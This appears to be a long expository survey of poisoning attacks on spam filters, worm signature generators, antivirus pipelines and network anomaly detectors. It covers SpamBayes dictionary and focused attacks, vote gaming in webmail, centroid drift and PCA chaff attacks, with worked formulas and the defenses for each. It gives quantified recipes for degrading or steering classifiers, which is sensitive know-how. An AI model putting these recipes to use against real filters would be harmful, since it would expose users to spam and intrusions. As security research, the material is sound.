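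Nelson and colleagues showed why an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should include as many words as possible. In SpamBayes, adding one word to an attack message doesn't change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. An extra word therefore has no drawback except the space it takes up, so the ideal attack message would contain every possible token, which a dictionary approximates in practice.

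They tried two word lists. One was the GNU Aspell spelling checker's dictionary of 98,568 English words. The other contained the 90,000 most common words in a collection of posts from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The lists shared about 61,000 words, but the Usenet list also had slang and common misspellings, which people use in email too.

Nelson and colleagues drew 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a collection of 92,189 assembled for the 2005 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research teams test their systems on shared data. The collection's legitimate mail comes largely from Enron. The researchers divided their sample into ten parts, trained the filter on nine and tested it on the tenth, then repeated this until each part had served once as the test. They ran the procedure with and without attack messages in the training data.

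With 101 attack messages, about 1 percent of the total, the Usenet list caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36 percent of the legitimate mail. The Aspell dictionary did less damage, but the researchers still thought it was enough that most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter. A simulated attack containing every possible token quickly caused the filter to label all legitimate mail as spam. The attacks had little effect on how the filter classified real spam.

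Barreno (2008) covers the same experiments in a doctoral thesis, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, and adds that the size of the training set and the proportion of spam in it, which ranged from 50 to 90 percent, made little difference to the results. A filter with five times as much training data is therefore about as vulnerable to an attacker who controls 1 percent of it, but the attacker has to send five times as many messages to control that share.

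Other filters used the same learning method, including BogoFilter and the one in Mozilla's Thunderbird email program. SpamAssassin used it too, but only as one component among many, and Barreno thought the attack might have little effect there.

### One percent of the messages, most of the words

The figure of 1 percent understates the size of the attack, because the attack messages were much longer than ordinary mail. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that 204 attack messages, 2 percent of the total, contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail with the Usenet list, and seven times as many with the Aspell dictionary. At 1 percent of the messages, the attacker therefore supplied roughly three quarters of all the tokens in the training data.

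The attack worked so well because SpamBayes counts a 90,000-word message as one spam message, just as it does a ten-word message, but the longer message changes the scores of 90,000 words. If words average seven letters plus a space, each attack message is about 700 kilobytes of plain text, which would be easy to notice.

An attacker could try to hide this by dividing the Usenet list among messages of 900 words each. But repeating every word 101 times would then take 10,100 messages, more than the filter's original training set. The extra messages would also triple the amount of spam, so each word would occur in a smaller share of it. In the worked example, the score for "turbine" would rise only to about 0.62 instead of 0.83.

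A shorter list is more promising for the attacker. Nelson and colleagues suggest that using only the most frequent words from a source resembling the victim's mail could make the messages smaller without losing much of the effect. They chose not to study how attackers might disguise such messages and how users might try to spot them. Their result is therefore good evidence that the learning method is flawed, but weaker evidence that anyone could have exploited the flaw against a real organization without being noticed.

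Earlier experiments had given mixed results. Graham-Cumming reports that in 2004 Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to spam and used it to train and test a filter. The filter's precision fell from 94 to 84 percent in one test and from 84 to 67 percent in another, where a third of the messages it flagged were legitimate.

Graham-Cumming also tried his own attack, meant to get spam delivered. He sent a filter messages that each contained a single made-up word, so that the growing number of different spam words would lower the score of every real spam word. It took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 spam messages past the filter, and the filter became slightly better at recognizing legitimate mail. He concluded that poisoning was real, but "either impractical or defeatable". He also recommended retraining filters regularly, which helps against evasion, but the dictionary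 attack depends on such retraining.

When Nelson and colleagues published their study, Justin Mason (2008) shared it with the SpamBayes mailing list in a post titled *interesting paper*. Mason had helped write the 2004 report and found the new attack very similar, but he had not seen spammers use it in the four years between them. He wondered how big the attack messages had to be, and suggested limiting the number of tokens the filter learns from any one message. He also thought it might be worth adopting one of the two defenses Nelson and colleagues had tested, which rejects training messages that make the filter worse. Amedee Van Gasse (2008) replied that he already did something similar by intuition when he trained a filter by hand.

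Mason's remark is one person's observation, but spammers did have a good reason not to use this attack. A spammer who ruins a filter does all the work, while every other spammer's mail gets through too. Rewording one's own advertisement takes less effort and doesn't help competitors.

### Blocking one expected message

An attacker who wants to stop a particular email needs far fewer words. Nelson and colleagues call this a focused attack. For example, a dishonest contractor sends the customer spam containing the names of competing companies, their products and their employees. Once the filter has trained on this spam, a rival's bid looks suspicious. Bids often follow a common template, which makes their wording easier to guess.

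If the attacker knew the exact text of the coming email, the best attack message would need all of its words and no others. The dictionary attack applies the same method when the attacker knows nothing about the email. Most real attackers would fall between these extremes, so the researchers measured how much the attacker had to know.

The experiment used 20 randomly chosen legitimate messages as targets and trained SpamBayes on an inbox of 5,000 other messages, half of them spam. It then added 300 attack messages and varied the chance that the attacker had guessed each word of the target. Guessing 30 percent of the words changed the filter's verdict on 60 percent of the targets from ham to unsure or spam. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90 percent of the time.

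A few good guesses are enough because they raise the scores of the guessed words far more than the scores of the other words fall. Suppose a rival company's name occurs in 10 of the 2,500 legitimate messages in this inbox and in none of the spam. If all 300 attack messages mention it, its score rises from about 0.05 to about 0.96. The scores of words the attacker failed to guess fall only slightly, because the filter has now seen more spam without them. Barreno shows the scores for three emails of which the attacker knew only 10 percent of the tokens. After the attack, the filter classified one as spam, one as unsure and one still as ham.

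The number of attack messages also matters, although the two accounts give different success rates. Nelson and colleagues reported that with 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32 percent of the time. Barreno's thesis describes a larger set of runs, with each of the 20 targets attacked ten times. With the same number of attack messages and half the words known, the filter misclassified nearly all the targets. The success rate evidently depends heavily on the test setup, and 20 targets are too few to determine it. In both accounts, the attack becomes stronger as the attacker learns more about the message.

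The focused attack is harder to notice than the dictionary attack. Its messages can be short, and the rest of the victim's mail arrives as usual. The customer who never receives a bid may assume that the company didn't send one. An operator who tests the retrained filter on old mail is also unlikely to notice the attack, because the message the attack targets hasn't arrived yet.

### Worm filters that block normal traffic

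Researchers had already found similar weaknesses in systems that protect networks from worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. Antivirus companies traditionally wrote a signature for each worm, a pattern of bytes that identifies it. Barreno notes that they took more than seven hours on average to respond to an email worm called MyDoom.BB in 2005. To respond faster, several research groups built systems that would write the signatures automatically.

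One of them, Autograph, first identified computers that appeared to be infected because they were scanning the network, as a worm does to find new victims. It then looked for patterns that recurred in those computers' traffic and wrote rules to block traffic containing those patterns.

Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, showed how an attacker can make Autograph, which writes its own blocking rules, block legitimate traffic on the network it protects. As Barreno describes it, the attacker's computer first scans the network so that Autograph marks it as infected. It then sends traffic that imitates legitimate requests for a particular resource. Autograph finds the recurring pattern and writes a rule that blocks everyone's requests for that resource. Chung and Mok called this an allergy attack because an immune system can also react to something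 harmless.

The label is wrong here because the imitation requests contain no worm. Autograph labels traffic according to the computer that sent it, and the attacker can easily make that computer behave suspiciously. A more accurate first stage would help. Some monitoring tools run a program and detect whether incoming data takes control of it, although this slows a server considerably.

But Newsome, Karp and Song, in *Paragraph* (2006), showed that accurate labels are not enough to protect a learner. They described a "delusive" adversary, whose samples are all correctly labeled but contain features chosen to mislead the learner. One method is to put features of normal traffic into real worm samples, so that no signature can catch the worm without also blocking legitimate traffic. They suggested that the same idea would work against spam filters, and Nelson and colleagues later tested it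 on a filter that people used.

The adversary could also use correct labels to let a worm through. Polygraph, another signature generator, could look for features present in every worm sample it had collected, and then block only traffic that contained all of them. Newsome and colleagues proposed adding a set of α useless features to the worm, with each copy including any given one with probability p. After Polygraph has collected s samples, some of the useless features will have appeared in all of them by chance and become part of the signature. A new copy that lacks even one of these features escapes. The expected share of worms that the signature misses is

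1 − p^(αpˢ).

If each of α useless features appears independently in a copy of the worm with probability p, a signature learned from s samples will contain an expected αpˢ of them. The chance that a new copy has them all is p raised to that number. The worm's author can evade the signature most often by setting p to e^(−1/s). With 400 useless features and 100 samples, the signature would then contain about 147 of them and miss 77 percent of new copies. Newsome and colleagues estimated that attacks of this kind could let a worm infect 33 percent of vulnerable computers, when Polygraph would otherwise have stopped it at 0.5 percent.

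### Doctored files and antivirus software

Attackers later did something similar to commercial antivirus products. Dennis Batchelder, who directed Microsoft's research on malware, told Reuters that many customers called in March 2013 because the company's antivirus program had quarantined a piece of printer code. After about six hours, he found that someone had inserted malicious code into the legitimate file. Microsoft had correctly classified the altered file as malware, but the clean file looked so similar that the program blocked it too.

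Over the following months, Batchelder's team found thousands of good files that someone had altered in this way. Avast also found doctored network drivers, in versions for many languages. Yuval Ben-Itzhak, the former chief technology officer of AVG, said that AVG had received waves of bad samples about four times a year for four years, the last in early 2013.

These attacks resemble the focused attack on SpamBayes. The attacker submits something that should be blocked and relies on the filter to also block a legitimate target that looks similar. Because antivirus companies copied each other's verdicts, one doctored file could mislead several products.

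Nobody has publicly established who was responsible. In a 2015 Reuters report, two former Kaspersky Lab employees alleged that the company had sabotaged rivals this way for more than ten years, most actively between 2009 and 2013. In their account, Kaspersky researchers spent weeks or months studying how competing products detected malware, then altered common software and sent it anonymously to VirusTotal. They said Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller companies he believed were copying his products. They also said Microsoft was a target because many smaller companies followed its verdicts, but they would not describe any particular attack in detail.

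Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false" and attributed them to disgruntled former employees. It said it had itself been a victim in 2012, when an unknown source uploaded bad files to VirusTotal. The company told Reuters that these led its products to misclassify files from China's Tencent, Russia's Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam. It also said that leading antivirus companies had met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to discuss the incidents, and that it was still unclear who was behind them.

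Reuters had no evidence connecting Kaspersky to the printer incident, and Avast's chief operating officer suspected malware writers of playing a prank on the industry. The case against Kaspersky therefore rests on two anonymous witnesses. There is much stronger evidence that somebody carried out such attacks, because executives at several competing companies described them on the record. Security executives told Reuters that false positives had since become much less of a problem, partly because companies accepted each other's verdicts less readily.

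### False reports against competitors

An attacker who can report someone else's content as harmful doesn't need to craft any content. Elie Bursztein (2018) described this attack in *Attacks against machine learning*, drawing on experience with Google's defenses against abuse, and called it feedback weaponization. He wrote that attackers use it to hurt competitors, take revenge and cover their own tracks. His example is a post from a black-market forum about how to "use Google" to take out a competitor.

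In 2017, users of the anonymous message board 4chan tried to lower the CNN app's ranking in Google's and Apple's app stores by leaving thousands of one-star ratings. They exploited the stores' use of users' judgments, which security filters that learn from feedback also rely on. Bursztein warned designers to expect attackers to turn any feedback mechanism against legitimate users and content. He gives no figures for how often such campaigns succeed, so his account doesn't show how much damage they do.

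A false report, unlike the SpamBayes attacks, is a lie about something the attacker didn't write. The dictionary attack works even if every user labels every message honestly. In principle, a careful reviewer could look at the competitor's page or message and see that the report is wrong, but a large service receives too many reports to check them all by hand.

Bursztein wrote that his team had seen countless cases of attackers artificially boosting legitimate content, sometimes to hide their own activity and sometimes to get innocent users punished. The owner of a photograph with hundreds of fake likes may therefore not have bought any of them.

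## Voting harmful mail into the inbox

False reports can also get harmful mail delivered. A spammer who holds accounts at a mail provider can send advertisements to those accounts and mark them "not spam". When the provider retrains its filter, the new version may treat similar advertisements as wanted and deliver them to everyone else. In this integrity attack, the attacker supplies false labels, whereas in the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, users labeled the attacker's spam correctly.

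*Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* (Attenberg, 2009) explains why services such as Gmail and Yahoo! Mail are open to this attack. Most users label very little of their mail, but together they provide training data on many millions of emails a day. Anyone can join, so spammers can create accounts and add their own labels to that data.

### From a spammer's accounts to everyone's inbox

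Suppose a provider trains its filter only on messages that users have labeled, 100,000 as spam and 100,000 as ham. The filter scores phrases by the raw formula that SpamBayes uses for words. A spammer sends an advertisement for a fake investment to 10,000 of the provider's users. The advertisement's main phrase does not appear in the training data, and the filter delivers the message. Three percent of the recipients, or 300 people, click "report spam". After the provider retrains the filter, the phrase occurs in 300 spam messages and no ham, so its score is 1 and the filter starts blocking the advertisement.

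The spammer now sends the message to 2,000 accounts they control, where it lands in the spam folder. A program opens each account and clicks "not spam". At the next retraining, the phrase occurs in 300 of 100,300 spam messages and 2,000 of 102,000 ham messages, and its score falls to about 0.13. The filter now counts the phrase as evidence that a message is legitimate.

The spammer had to outvote only the 300 people who complained, not all 10,000 who received the advertisement. Votes from 300 accounts would have been enough to lower the phrase's score to 0.5, where it is no evidence either way. The advertisement also drew few new complaints while the filter was blocking it, because few people look in their spam folders.

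Once the advertisement reaches inboxes again, users resume complaining, and the filter will eventually learn to block it unless the spammer keeps voting. False votes therefore delay the block, which may be enough for a campaign that lasts a few days.

### What web mail providers have found

Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of voting data from a large web mail provider and found spammers voting spam into the inbox on a large scale, which they called a vote gaming attack. The spammers used programs called bots to control many compromised accounts. The bots sent spam from these accounts and voted "not spam" on spam that arrived in them. Because the votes made spam look legitimate, the computers that sent it could keep sending for longer.

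A single false vote looks much like an honest mistake or an unusual preference. The researchers therefore used clustering, which groups items by similarity, to find accounts involved in the attack. In a dissertation published the same year, *Mitigating spam using network-level features*, Ramachandran (2011) explained why group behavior is useful evidence. More than 90 percent of spam came from botnets, or networks of hijacked computers, and a bot cannot act independently of the others in its network. A spammer can easily switch to a new sending address, but has more difficulty making thousands of bots behave like unrelated people.

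The method flagged 1.1 million accounts as potentially compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17 percent. It was nearly ten times as effective as existing clustering methods, which researchers had built to find bots that send spam. Those methods may miss accounts that mostly vote. If the false positive rate has its usual meaning, the new method would wrongly flag 1,700 of every million honest accounts. Ignoring votes from flagged accounts would do much less harm than closing the accounts, which would lock out many real customers.

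Google disclosed similar attacks on Gmail in 2018. Bursztein wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting massive amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large campaigns between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein called the technique model skewing because the attackers try to shift a classifier's learned boundary between good and bad inputs.

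The disclosure doesn't include how far that boundary moved, how many accounts were involved, how many votes they cast or how much extra spam reached inboxes. It is good evidence that spammers tried to poison Gmail's filter, but it doesn't show that they succeeded. It also can't cover any campaign that Google failed to notice.

Gmail's design may have limited the damage. According to Bursztein, it combined a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep learning classifier and some methods that Google kept secret. An attacker who skews one of these doesn't necessarily change the final verdict. This protection is weaker if several components learn from the same votes. In the early version of Gmail that Taylor and colleagues described, users' clicks affected both the learned rules and the senders' reputations.

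Spammers were still casting false votes about seven years after Ramachandran and colleagues described the practice. This suggests, but only weakly, that some of them thought it worked, because voting takes little effort for someone who already controls the accounts. Accounts were also easy to get. Bursztein describes black-market forums that routinely sold them, and thinks these forums grew largely because so many companies limited what each account or internet address could do.

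### Random mistakes and coordinated ones

Honest users also click the wrong button, and mail filters tolerate many of these mistakes. Whether a filter can tolerate a given number of wrong labels depends mainly on how the labels are distributed.

Take a filter that trains on equal numbers of spam and ham, and a word with the score P. Suppose users mislabel a random share e of all messages. Some of the spam that contains the word then counts as ham, and some of the ham that contains it counts as spam. The new score is

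P′ = (1 − e)P + e(1 − P).

If 5 percent of the labels are wrong, a score of 0.9 falls to 0.86 and a score of 0.2 rises to 0.23. Every score moves slightly toward 0.5, but none crosses it unless more than half of the labels are wrong. The shift doesn't favor any particular kind of spam.

Suppose the filter has learned from 10,000 spam messages and 10,000 ham messages, and one spam campaign's main phrase appears in 400 of the spam messages and none of the ham. Random errors of 5 percent produce 1,000 wrong labels. About 20 of these are on the campaign's messages, so the phrase still scores 0.95. If an attacker instead gets 380 of the campaign's 400 messages labeled as ham, and everyone else labels correctly, the phrase scores about 0.05.

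The attacker has reversed the filter's verdict on the phrase with fewer than half as many wrong labels. In the attacked data, 1.9 percent of all labels are wrong, which is lower than the human error rates of 4, 5 and 16 percent that Sculley and Cormack give in *Going Mini* for three public collections of email. An operator who measured only the overall rate of wrong labels would see nothing unusual.

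Real users' mistakes fall somewhere between these two cases. *Genre-based decomposition of email class noise* (2009) found that people's labeling errors depend substantially on the content of the message, although studies of data cleaning often assume that errors are spread evenly. A remedy that works on evenly spread errors may fail on real ones, as Sculley and Cormack found in *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback* (2008). They modified several filters to better tolerate wrong labels. The changes worked against uniform random errors, but natural errors remained a difficult problem.

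According to Cormack and Kołcz, the changes improved the filters in that study, but the filters still performed far worse than they had with correct labels. One modified filter penalized complicated rules more heavily, so that a few odd examples would affect it less. It did well with artificial errors but was mediocre with natural ones. When many users make the same mistake, the simplest rule that fits the data includes that mistake.

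Another remedy is to remove suspicious examples before training. Cormack and Kołcz describe a method that discards any example whose label contradicts a classifier's confident prediction. The study of email genres found that techniques based on a classifier's confidence tend to pick out the messages people mislabel. They are less suited to a vote gaming attack on a new campaign, because the classifier may not make a confident prediction about it. They could even help the spammer if a new scam closely resembles legitimate mail, because the classifier will confidently label it ham and the cleaning step will discard the honest complaints.

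Cormack and Mojdeh, in *Autonomous Personal Filtering Improves Global Spam Filter Performance*, tested whether a filter can become more accurate than the labels it learns from. They used 123,100 messages that a commercial desktop filter had classified by comparing each one with a database of spam that people had reported. The researchers trained other filters on these verdicts, including the wrong ones, and compared how much spam each filter missed when it wrongly blocked 0.63 percent of legitimate mail.

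| Filter | Spam missed |
|---|---|
| The commercial desktop filter | 6.64% |
| Logistic regression, trained on the desktop filter's verdicts | 5.98% |
| Naive Bayes, trained on the same verdicts | 0.29% |
| Logistic regression, trained on correct labels for at most 1,000 messages | 0.04% |

Naive Bayes, which counts words in spam and ham much as SpamBayes does, got rid of nearly all the mistakes. Logistic regression adjusts a weight for each feature until the weights separate spam from ham. It reproduced most of the mistakes, even though the researchers had reduced its learning rate to an eighth of the usual value to make it more tolerant of errors.

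Cormack and Mojdeh explain that a filter can overcome errors that look like noise to it, but learns to repeat errors that follow a pattern it can recognize. The desktop filter's mistakes depended partly on which messages other people happened to report, which is hard to predict from a message's wording. SpamAssassin's mistakes are easier to learn because it relies partly on patterns in the text. On a second collection of mail, naive Bayes trained on SpamAssassin's verdicts missed 18.9 percent of the spam, while SpamAssassin itself missed 16.7 percent.

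These experiments involved no attacker, but the explanation suggests that coordinated votes are especially damaging. The false labels in a voting campaign all belong to messages with similar wording, links or senders, and a learning filter is good at finding such patterns.

### A filter for one user and a filter for millions

A spammer gains nothing from voting if every user has a separate filter, because votes from the spammer's accounts train only the filters on those accounts. To falsify the labels in other people's filters, the spammer would have to take over each victim's account. With a shared filter, the spammer can vote from accounts that anyone can open, and everyone who uses the service may receive the spam.

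Personal filters can also be very accurate. Cormack and Mojdeh tested one on 266,424 messages that a single person received between July 2008 and March 2009, and forwarded the same mail to a leading web mail service. At the same false positive rate, the service's filter missed 0.81 percent of the spam and the personal filter missed 0.04 percent. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the service, because nobody used its buttons to correct its mistakes. The personal filter set aside 3,843 uncertain messages for its owner to judge, or about 14 a day, which is more work than most people would do for a spam filter.

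A shared filter needs much less feedback from each user. In the fake investment example, 300 complaints were enough to protect all of the provider's other users, most of whom had never seen the advertisement. With personal filters, each of them would have had to receive and report it first. A provider that switched to personal filters to stop false votes would therefore lose this protection.

The dictionary attack can still poison personal filters, because it needs no false labels. The attacker has to send the messages to each victim separately, but doesn't need control of any account.

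Personal filters also help with gray mail, which some honest users consider spam and others don't. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008) finds that even the best possible shared filter would be unsatisfactory for such messages. It proposes adding a small model of each user's preferences to the shared filter, a change that caught up to 40 percent more spam.

The spammer's accounts are also harder to detect because honest users disagree about what is spam. A vote for an advertisement may come from a bot or from someone who likes the product. A personal model makes this distinction less important, because the provider can deliver the advertisement only to the people who voted for it.

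Memory requirements used to be an obstacle to giving every user a personal filter. A provider has to keep its filters in fast memory, and strong filters of the time used about a million features each. In *Going Mini*, Sculley and Cormack tried personal filters with only 2 to 64 features, plus the shared filter's output as an additional input. The combination equaled or outperformed the best filters that used all the features.

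In a mixed system like this, a campaign of false votes can still shift the shared filter. Users who report the resulting spam train their own small filters to give the shared verdict less weight on similar messages. Most users never report anything, so they get whatever the shared filter lets through.

### Harmless mail sent before the campaign

A spammer can also influence a filter without any false labels, by sending harmless mail that resembles a later spam campaign. Barreno and colleagues call this "the spam foretold". In their example, the spammer rearranges the words of a pitch for watches into friendly advice.

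A spammer can lower a word's score more easily in this way if the word has appeared in few spam messages. Suppose a filter has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages. The word "watch" occurs in 60 of the spam messages and 20 of the ham messages, so its raw score is 0.75. The spammer sends 200 harmless messages containing the word, and the filter learns them as ham. The score falls to about 0.22. If the same 200 messages also contain "Viagra", which had occurred in 1,000 spam messages and no ham, that word's score falls only from 1 to about 0.84.

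Recipients also have to welcome the harmless messages, or at least tolerate them. If enough of them click "report spam", the filter will treat the words as stronger signs of spam. The spammer could avoid this by sending the messages to accounts they control.

Reviewers would have trouble stopping this attack because the messages they check are harmless and correctly labeled, and they can't know what the spammer plans to send next. A false vote is easier to catch, since a reviewer can read the advertisement and see that the label is wrong.

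Barreno and colleagues present the attack as a hypothetical scenario for a filter that checks only which words occur, and they don't report that anyone has used it. A filter that also uses word order could distinguish the advice from the advertisement. The spammer would then need harmless messages that resemble the advertisement more closely, which recipients are more likely to report.

Spammers can avoid this difficulty by exploiting sender reputations, which depend on how much wanted mail a sender has sent and not on its wording. A spammer could build a good reputation by sending harmless mail on any subject, then send spam from the same address. How much spam gets through depends on how quickly the provider updates the reputation.

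## How learning speed sets what an attacker can move

If the provider updates reputations slowly, such a spammer can send a lot of spam before losing a good reputation, but if it updates them quickly, the spammer can earn a good reputation in a few days. A small mathematical model shows what an operator gains and loses at different speeds.

### A detector with a running center

An anomaly detector learns what normal behavior looks like and flags anything that differs too much from it. Suppose one such detector watches the requests arriving at a web server. It represents each request as a point, with similar requests close together, and keeps a record of where the center of the normal ones lies. It blocks any request that is farther than a distance r from the center. Every night, the operator moves the center part of the way toward the average of that day's data:

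c′ = (1 − η)c + ηx.

Here c is the old center, c′ is the new one and x is the day's average. The learning speed η (eta) is between 0 and 1. The center mostly reflects the last few weeks at η = 0.1 and the last several months at η = 0.01.

Suppose normal behavior drifts away from the center by a distance v each day, and each update closes a fraction η of the gap. The gap settles at v/η, where the drift equals the amount each update closes. If v is 0.02, the center lags by 0.2 at η = 0.1 and by 2 at η = 0.01.

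If r is 1, a lag of 2 puts the middle of the normal traffic far outside the region the detector accepts, so the detector blocks most legitimate requests. A detector that learns only from requests it has accepted might never catch up.

### A steady attacker and a short burst

Now suppose normal behavior stays centered at 0 and an attacker supplies a share ν (nu) of the data. The attacker wants to send a harmful request that lies just outside the accepted region. To move the region, they send harmless requests at its edge, each at a distance r from the region's current center in the direction of the harmful request.

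The honest data average 0 and the attacker's data average c + r, so the day's average is ν(c + r). Putting this into the update rule gives

c′ = c + η[νr − (1 − ν)c].

The attacker pushes the center by the same amount every day, ηνr. The honest data pull it back by η(1 − ν)c, which increases as the center moves away from them. The center stops moving when the push and the pull are equal, at a final shift of

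νr / (1 − ν).

The learning speed η multiplies both the push and the pull, so it doesn't affect the final shift, only how quickly the center reaches it. Each update covers a fraction η(1 − ν) of the remaining distance. With r = 1 and ν = 0.2, the final shift is 0.25, and the center covers half of that in about 9 days at η = 0.1 and about 87 days at η = 0.01.

An attacker might briefly supply all the data, for example on a quiet server over a holiday weekend or on a new service with few users. No honest data then pulls the center back, so it moves by ηr every day until the burst ends. In three days it moves 0.3 at the faster learning speed, farther than the steady attacker could ever move it, but only 0.03 at the slower one.

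| | η = 0.1 | η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Lag when normal behavior drifts by 0.02 a day | 0.2 | 2 |
| Final shift when the attacker supplies 20% of the data | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Time to reach half of that shift | about 9 days | about 87 days |
| Shift when the attacker supplies all the data for three days | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The attacker's share of the feedback limits how far a steady attack can shift the filter. Faster learning lets the attack reach that limit sooner and makes a short burst more effective.

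The slow detector also takes longer to recover. After the burst, honest data undo half the shift in about 7 days at η = 0.1 and about 69 days at η = 0.01. But a long-lasting shift of 0.03 does not help the attacker if the harmful request is 0.1 outside the boundary.

### The best speed still leaves an error

An operator who has to deal with both drift and bursts can calculate a compromise. In the worst case, the attacker pushes the center in the direction opposite to the drift, so the shift from a burst of k days adds to the existing lag. The sum is

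v/η + kηr.

Normal behavior also moves by kv during the burst, the same amount at every learning speed. The sum is smallest when η = √(v/(kr)), where it equals 2√(kvr). In the example, the best speed is about 0.08, which gives a sum of 0.49, compared with 2.03 at η = 0.01 and 1.54 at η = 0.5.

Even the best learning speed leaves some error, which grows with the rate of drift and the length of the burst. If normal behavior drifted four times as fast, the smallest possible total error would double.

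Learning slowly doesn't help against a steady attacker who pushes the center against the drift. The final gap is (v/η + νr)/(1 − ν), which grows from 0.5 at a learning rate of η = 0.1 to 2.75 at η = 0.01. The attacker's data also dilute the honest data, so the center follows the drift less closely than it would without the attack.

### Detectors that never forget

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) analyzed the same attack and tested it on real web traffic. Their detector updates after every request instead of once a night. With a memory of n requests, each new request moves the center 1/n of the way toward itself, so 1/n takes the place of η. They assumed that the attacker always knows where the center is, since anyone who can observe the server's traffic can estimate it.

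A detector that never discards old requests is much harder to move. Nelson and Joseph showed this in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov later gave a new proof. If the detector starts with n requests and the attacker supplies all the data after that, i attack requests shift the center by at most ln(1 + i/n) times the radius r. Starting from 1,000 requests, the attacker needs at least 1,718 more to move the center by one radius and at least 147,413 to move it by five. If the detector keeps only 1,000 requests at a time, 1,000 attack requests are enough to move the center by one radius and 5,000 are enough to move it by five.

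The attacker needs so many requests because each one counts for less than the one before. Honest requests also count for less, so the detector becomes slower to follow real changes. If normal behavior drifts steadily, the average of its whole history lags behind by half the distance that behavior has moved since the start. Kloft and Laskov consider unlimited memory a poor solution because operators update these detectors to follow such changes.

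If a detector makes room for each new request by discarding the oldest stored request or a random one, the attacker makes the same steady progress as against the running center. In simulations, the attacker also made steady progress when the detector discarded the stored request most similar to the new one, even though this rule seems safer because it keeps the memory varied. Progress was faster when the detector used more features. On real traffic with a memory of 250 requests, the attacker got each of 20 kinds of exploit accepted after replacing at most 35 percent of the memory, or fewer than 90 requests.

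### How much traffic an attacker needs

For an attacker who supplies only a share of the traffic, Kloft and Laskov derived the same limit as above, ν/(1 − ν) radii. Turned around, it gives the share the attacker needs. If an exploit lies D radii outside the boundary, that share is

D / (1 + D).

The researchers calculated the share of traffic an attacker would need to supply for 20 kinds of attack on web servers, using ordinary requests recorded at a German research institute. The exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the boundary, so the attacker needed between 5.5 and 15.2 percent of the traffic. The researchers then simulated an attack for which the formula gave 15.2 percent. It failed when the attacker supplied 14 percent and succeeded at 16 percent.

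The experiment supports the formula well, but it covers only one exploit and one server's traffic. Whether the required share protects a website depends on how busy the site is. Kloft and Laskov point out that generating so much traffic on a very popular site could cost more than the attack is worth. On a site with 1,000 requests a day, though, 15 percent of the traffic is fewer than 200 requests.

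The limit also assumes that the detector keeps learning from all honest requests. A detector that learns only from accepted requests ignores the honest ones that fall outside the boundary as the center moves. If an attacker supplies 20 percent of the requests and the detector rejects half of the honest ones, the attacker's share of the training data rises to 33 percent. The larger share moves the center further, which causes more rejections.

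To prevent this, Kloft and Laskov propose that the operator stop the updates and restore an earlier version whenever the false positive rate exceeds a limit α. The shift can then be at most

[ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

radii on average. With ν = 0.2 and α = 0.005, this is about 0.256 instead of 0.25, so a strict limit on false positives prevents nearly all of the extra shift. The operator has to measure false positives reliably for this to work. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the rate before the detector learns from any of it.

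### Slow poisoning of a network detector

Gradual poisoning also works on detectors without a single center. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, studied one that monitors a whole computer network. They used data from Abilene, an American backbone network with 12 main nodes. The data give the volume of traffic on each link every five minutes, or 2,016 times a week.

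Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few patterns that account for most of this variation. The detector learned four patterns from a week of traffic and flagged any traffic in the next week that didn't fit them well.

The attacker in the study wants to flood one route with traffic without triggering an alarm. During the week before the flood, they send varying amounts of junk traffic, called chaff, along that route. PCA picks out the largest variations, so the retrained detector learns that big swings on this route are normal, and the flood looks less unusual.

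Without poisoning, the detector missed 4 percent of the floods. It missed about 8 percent when the attacker added an average of 4 percent to the traffic on the route's links, and 24 percent, a sixfold increase, when the attacker added 10 percent. Rubinstein's later dissertation, *Secure Learning and Learning for Security*, reports a sevenfold increase for the same amount of extra traffic. The attack was more effective when the attacker could see the existing traffic and added most of the extra traffic when the links were already busy.

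The researchers also tested a slower attack they called Boiling Frog, in which the attacker increases the chaff over several weeks. When traffic grew by only 5 percent a week for three weeks, the attacker had a 50 percent chance of getting a flood past the detector. Each week's chaff made the next week's look more normal to the detector. This is similar to the running-center model, where the attacker always stays at the edge of the current boundary.

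Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, compared attacks that increased the chaff by 1, 2, 5 or 15 percent a week. Growth of 5 or 15 percent greatly increased the number of missed floods within a few weeks. Growth of 1 or 2 percent took many weeks to achieve the same result but was harder to notice, so an operator who looks only for sudden changes may miss a slow attack.

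The attacker's choice of route also matters. Nelson found that the ordinary PCA detector was especially easy to evade on the routes between Chicago and Los Angeles, even without poisoning. The running-center model leaves this out because it treats every direction alike.

A better learning method can reduce the effect of chaff without slowing the updates. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) introduced a detector based on robust statistics, which give extreme values less influence. Nelson reports that it performed about as well as the original detector on clean data and lost only a little accuracy with 10 percent chaff.

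### A limit for every learner

A better method can't remove the attacker's influence entirely. Kearns and Li proved the worst-case limit mentioned earlier in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, showing that a learner can achieve an error rate of at most ε only if an attacker supplies less than ε/(1 + ε) of its examples. Their proof constructs two situations that call for different rules but produce identical training data.

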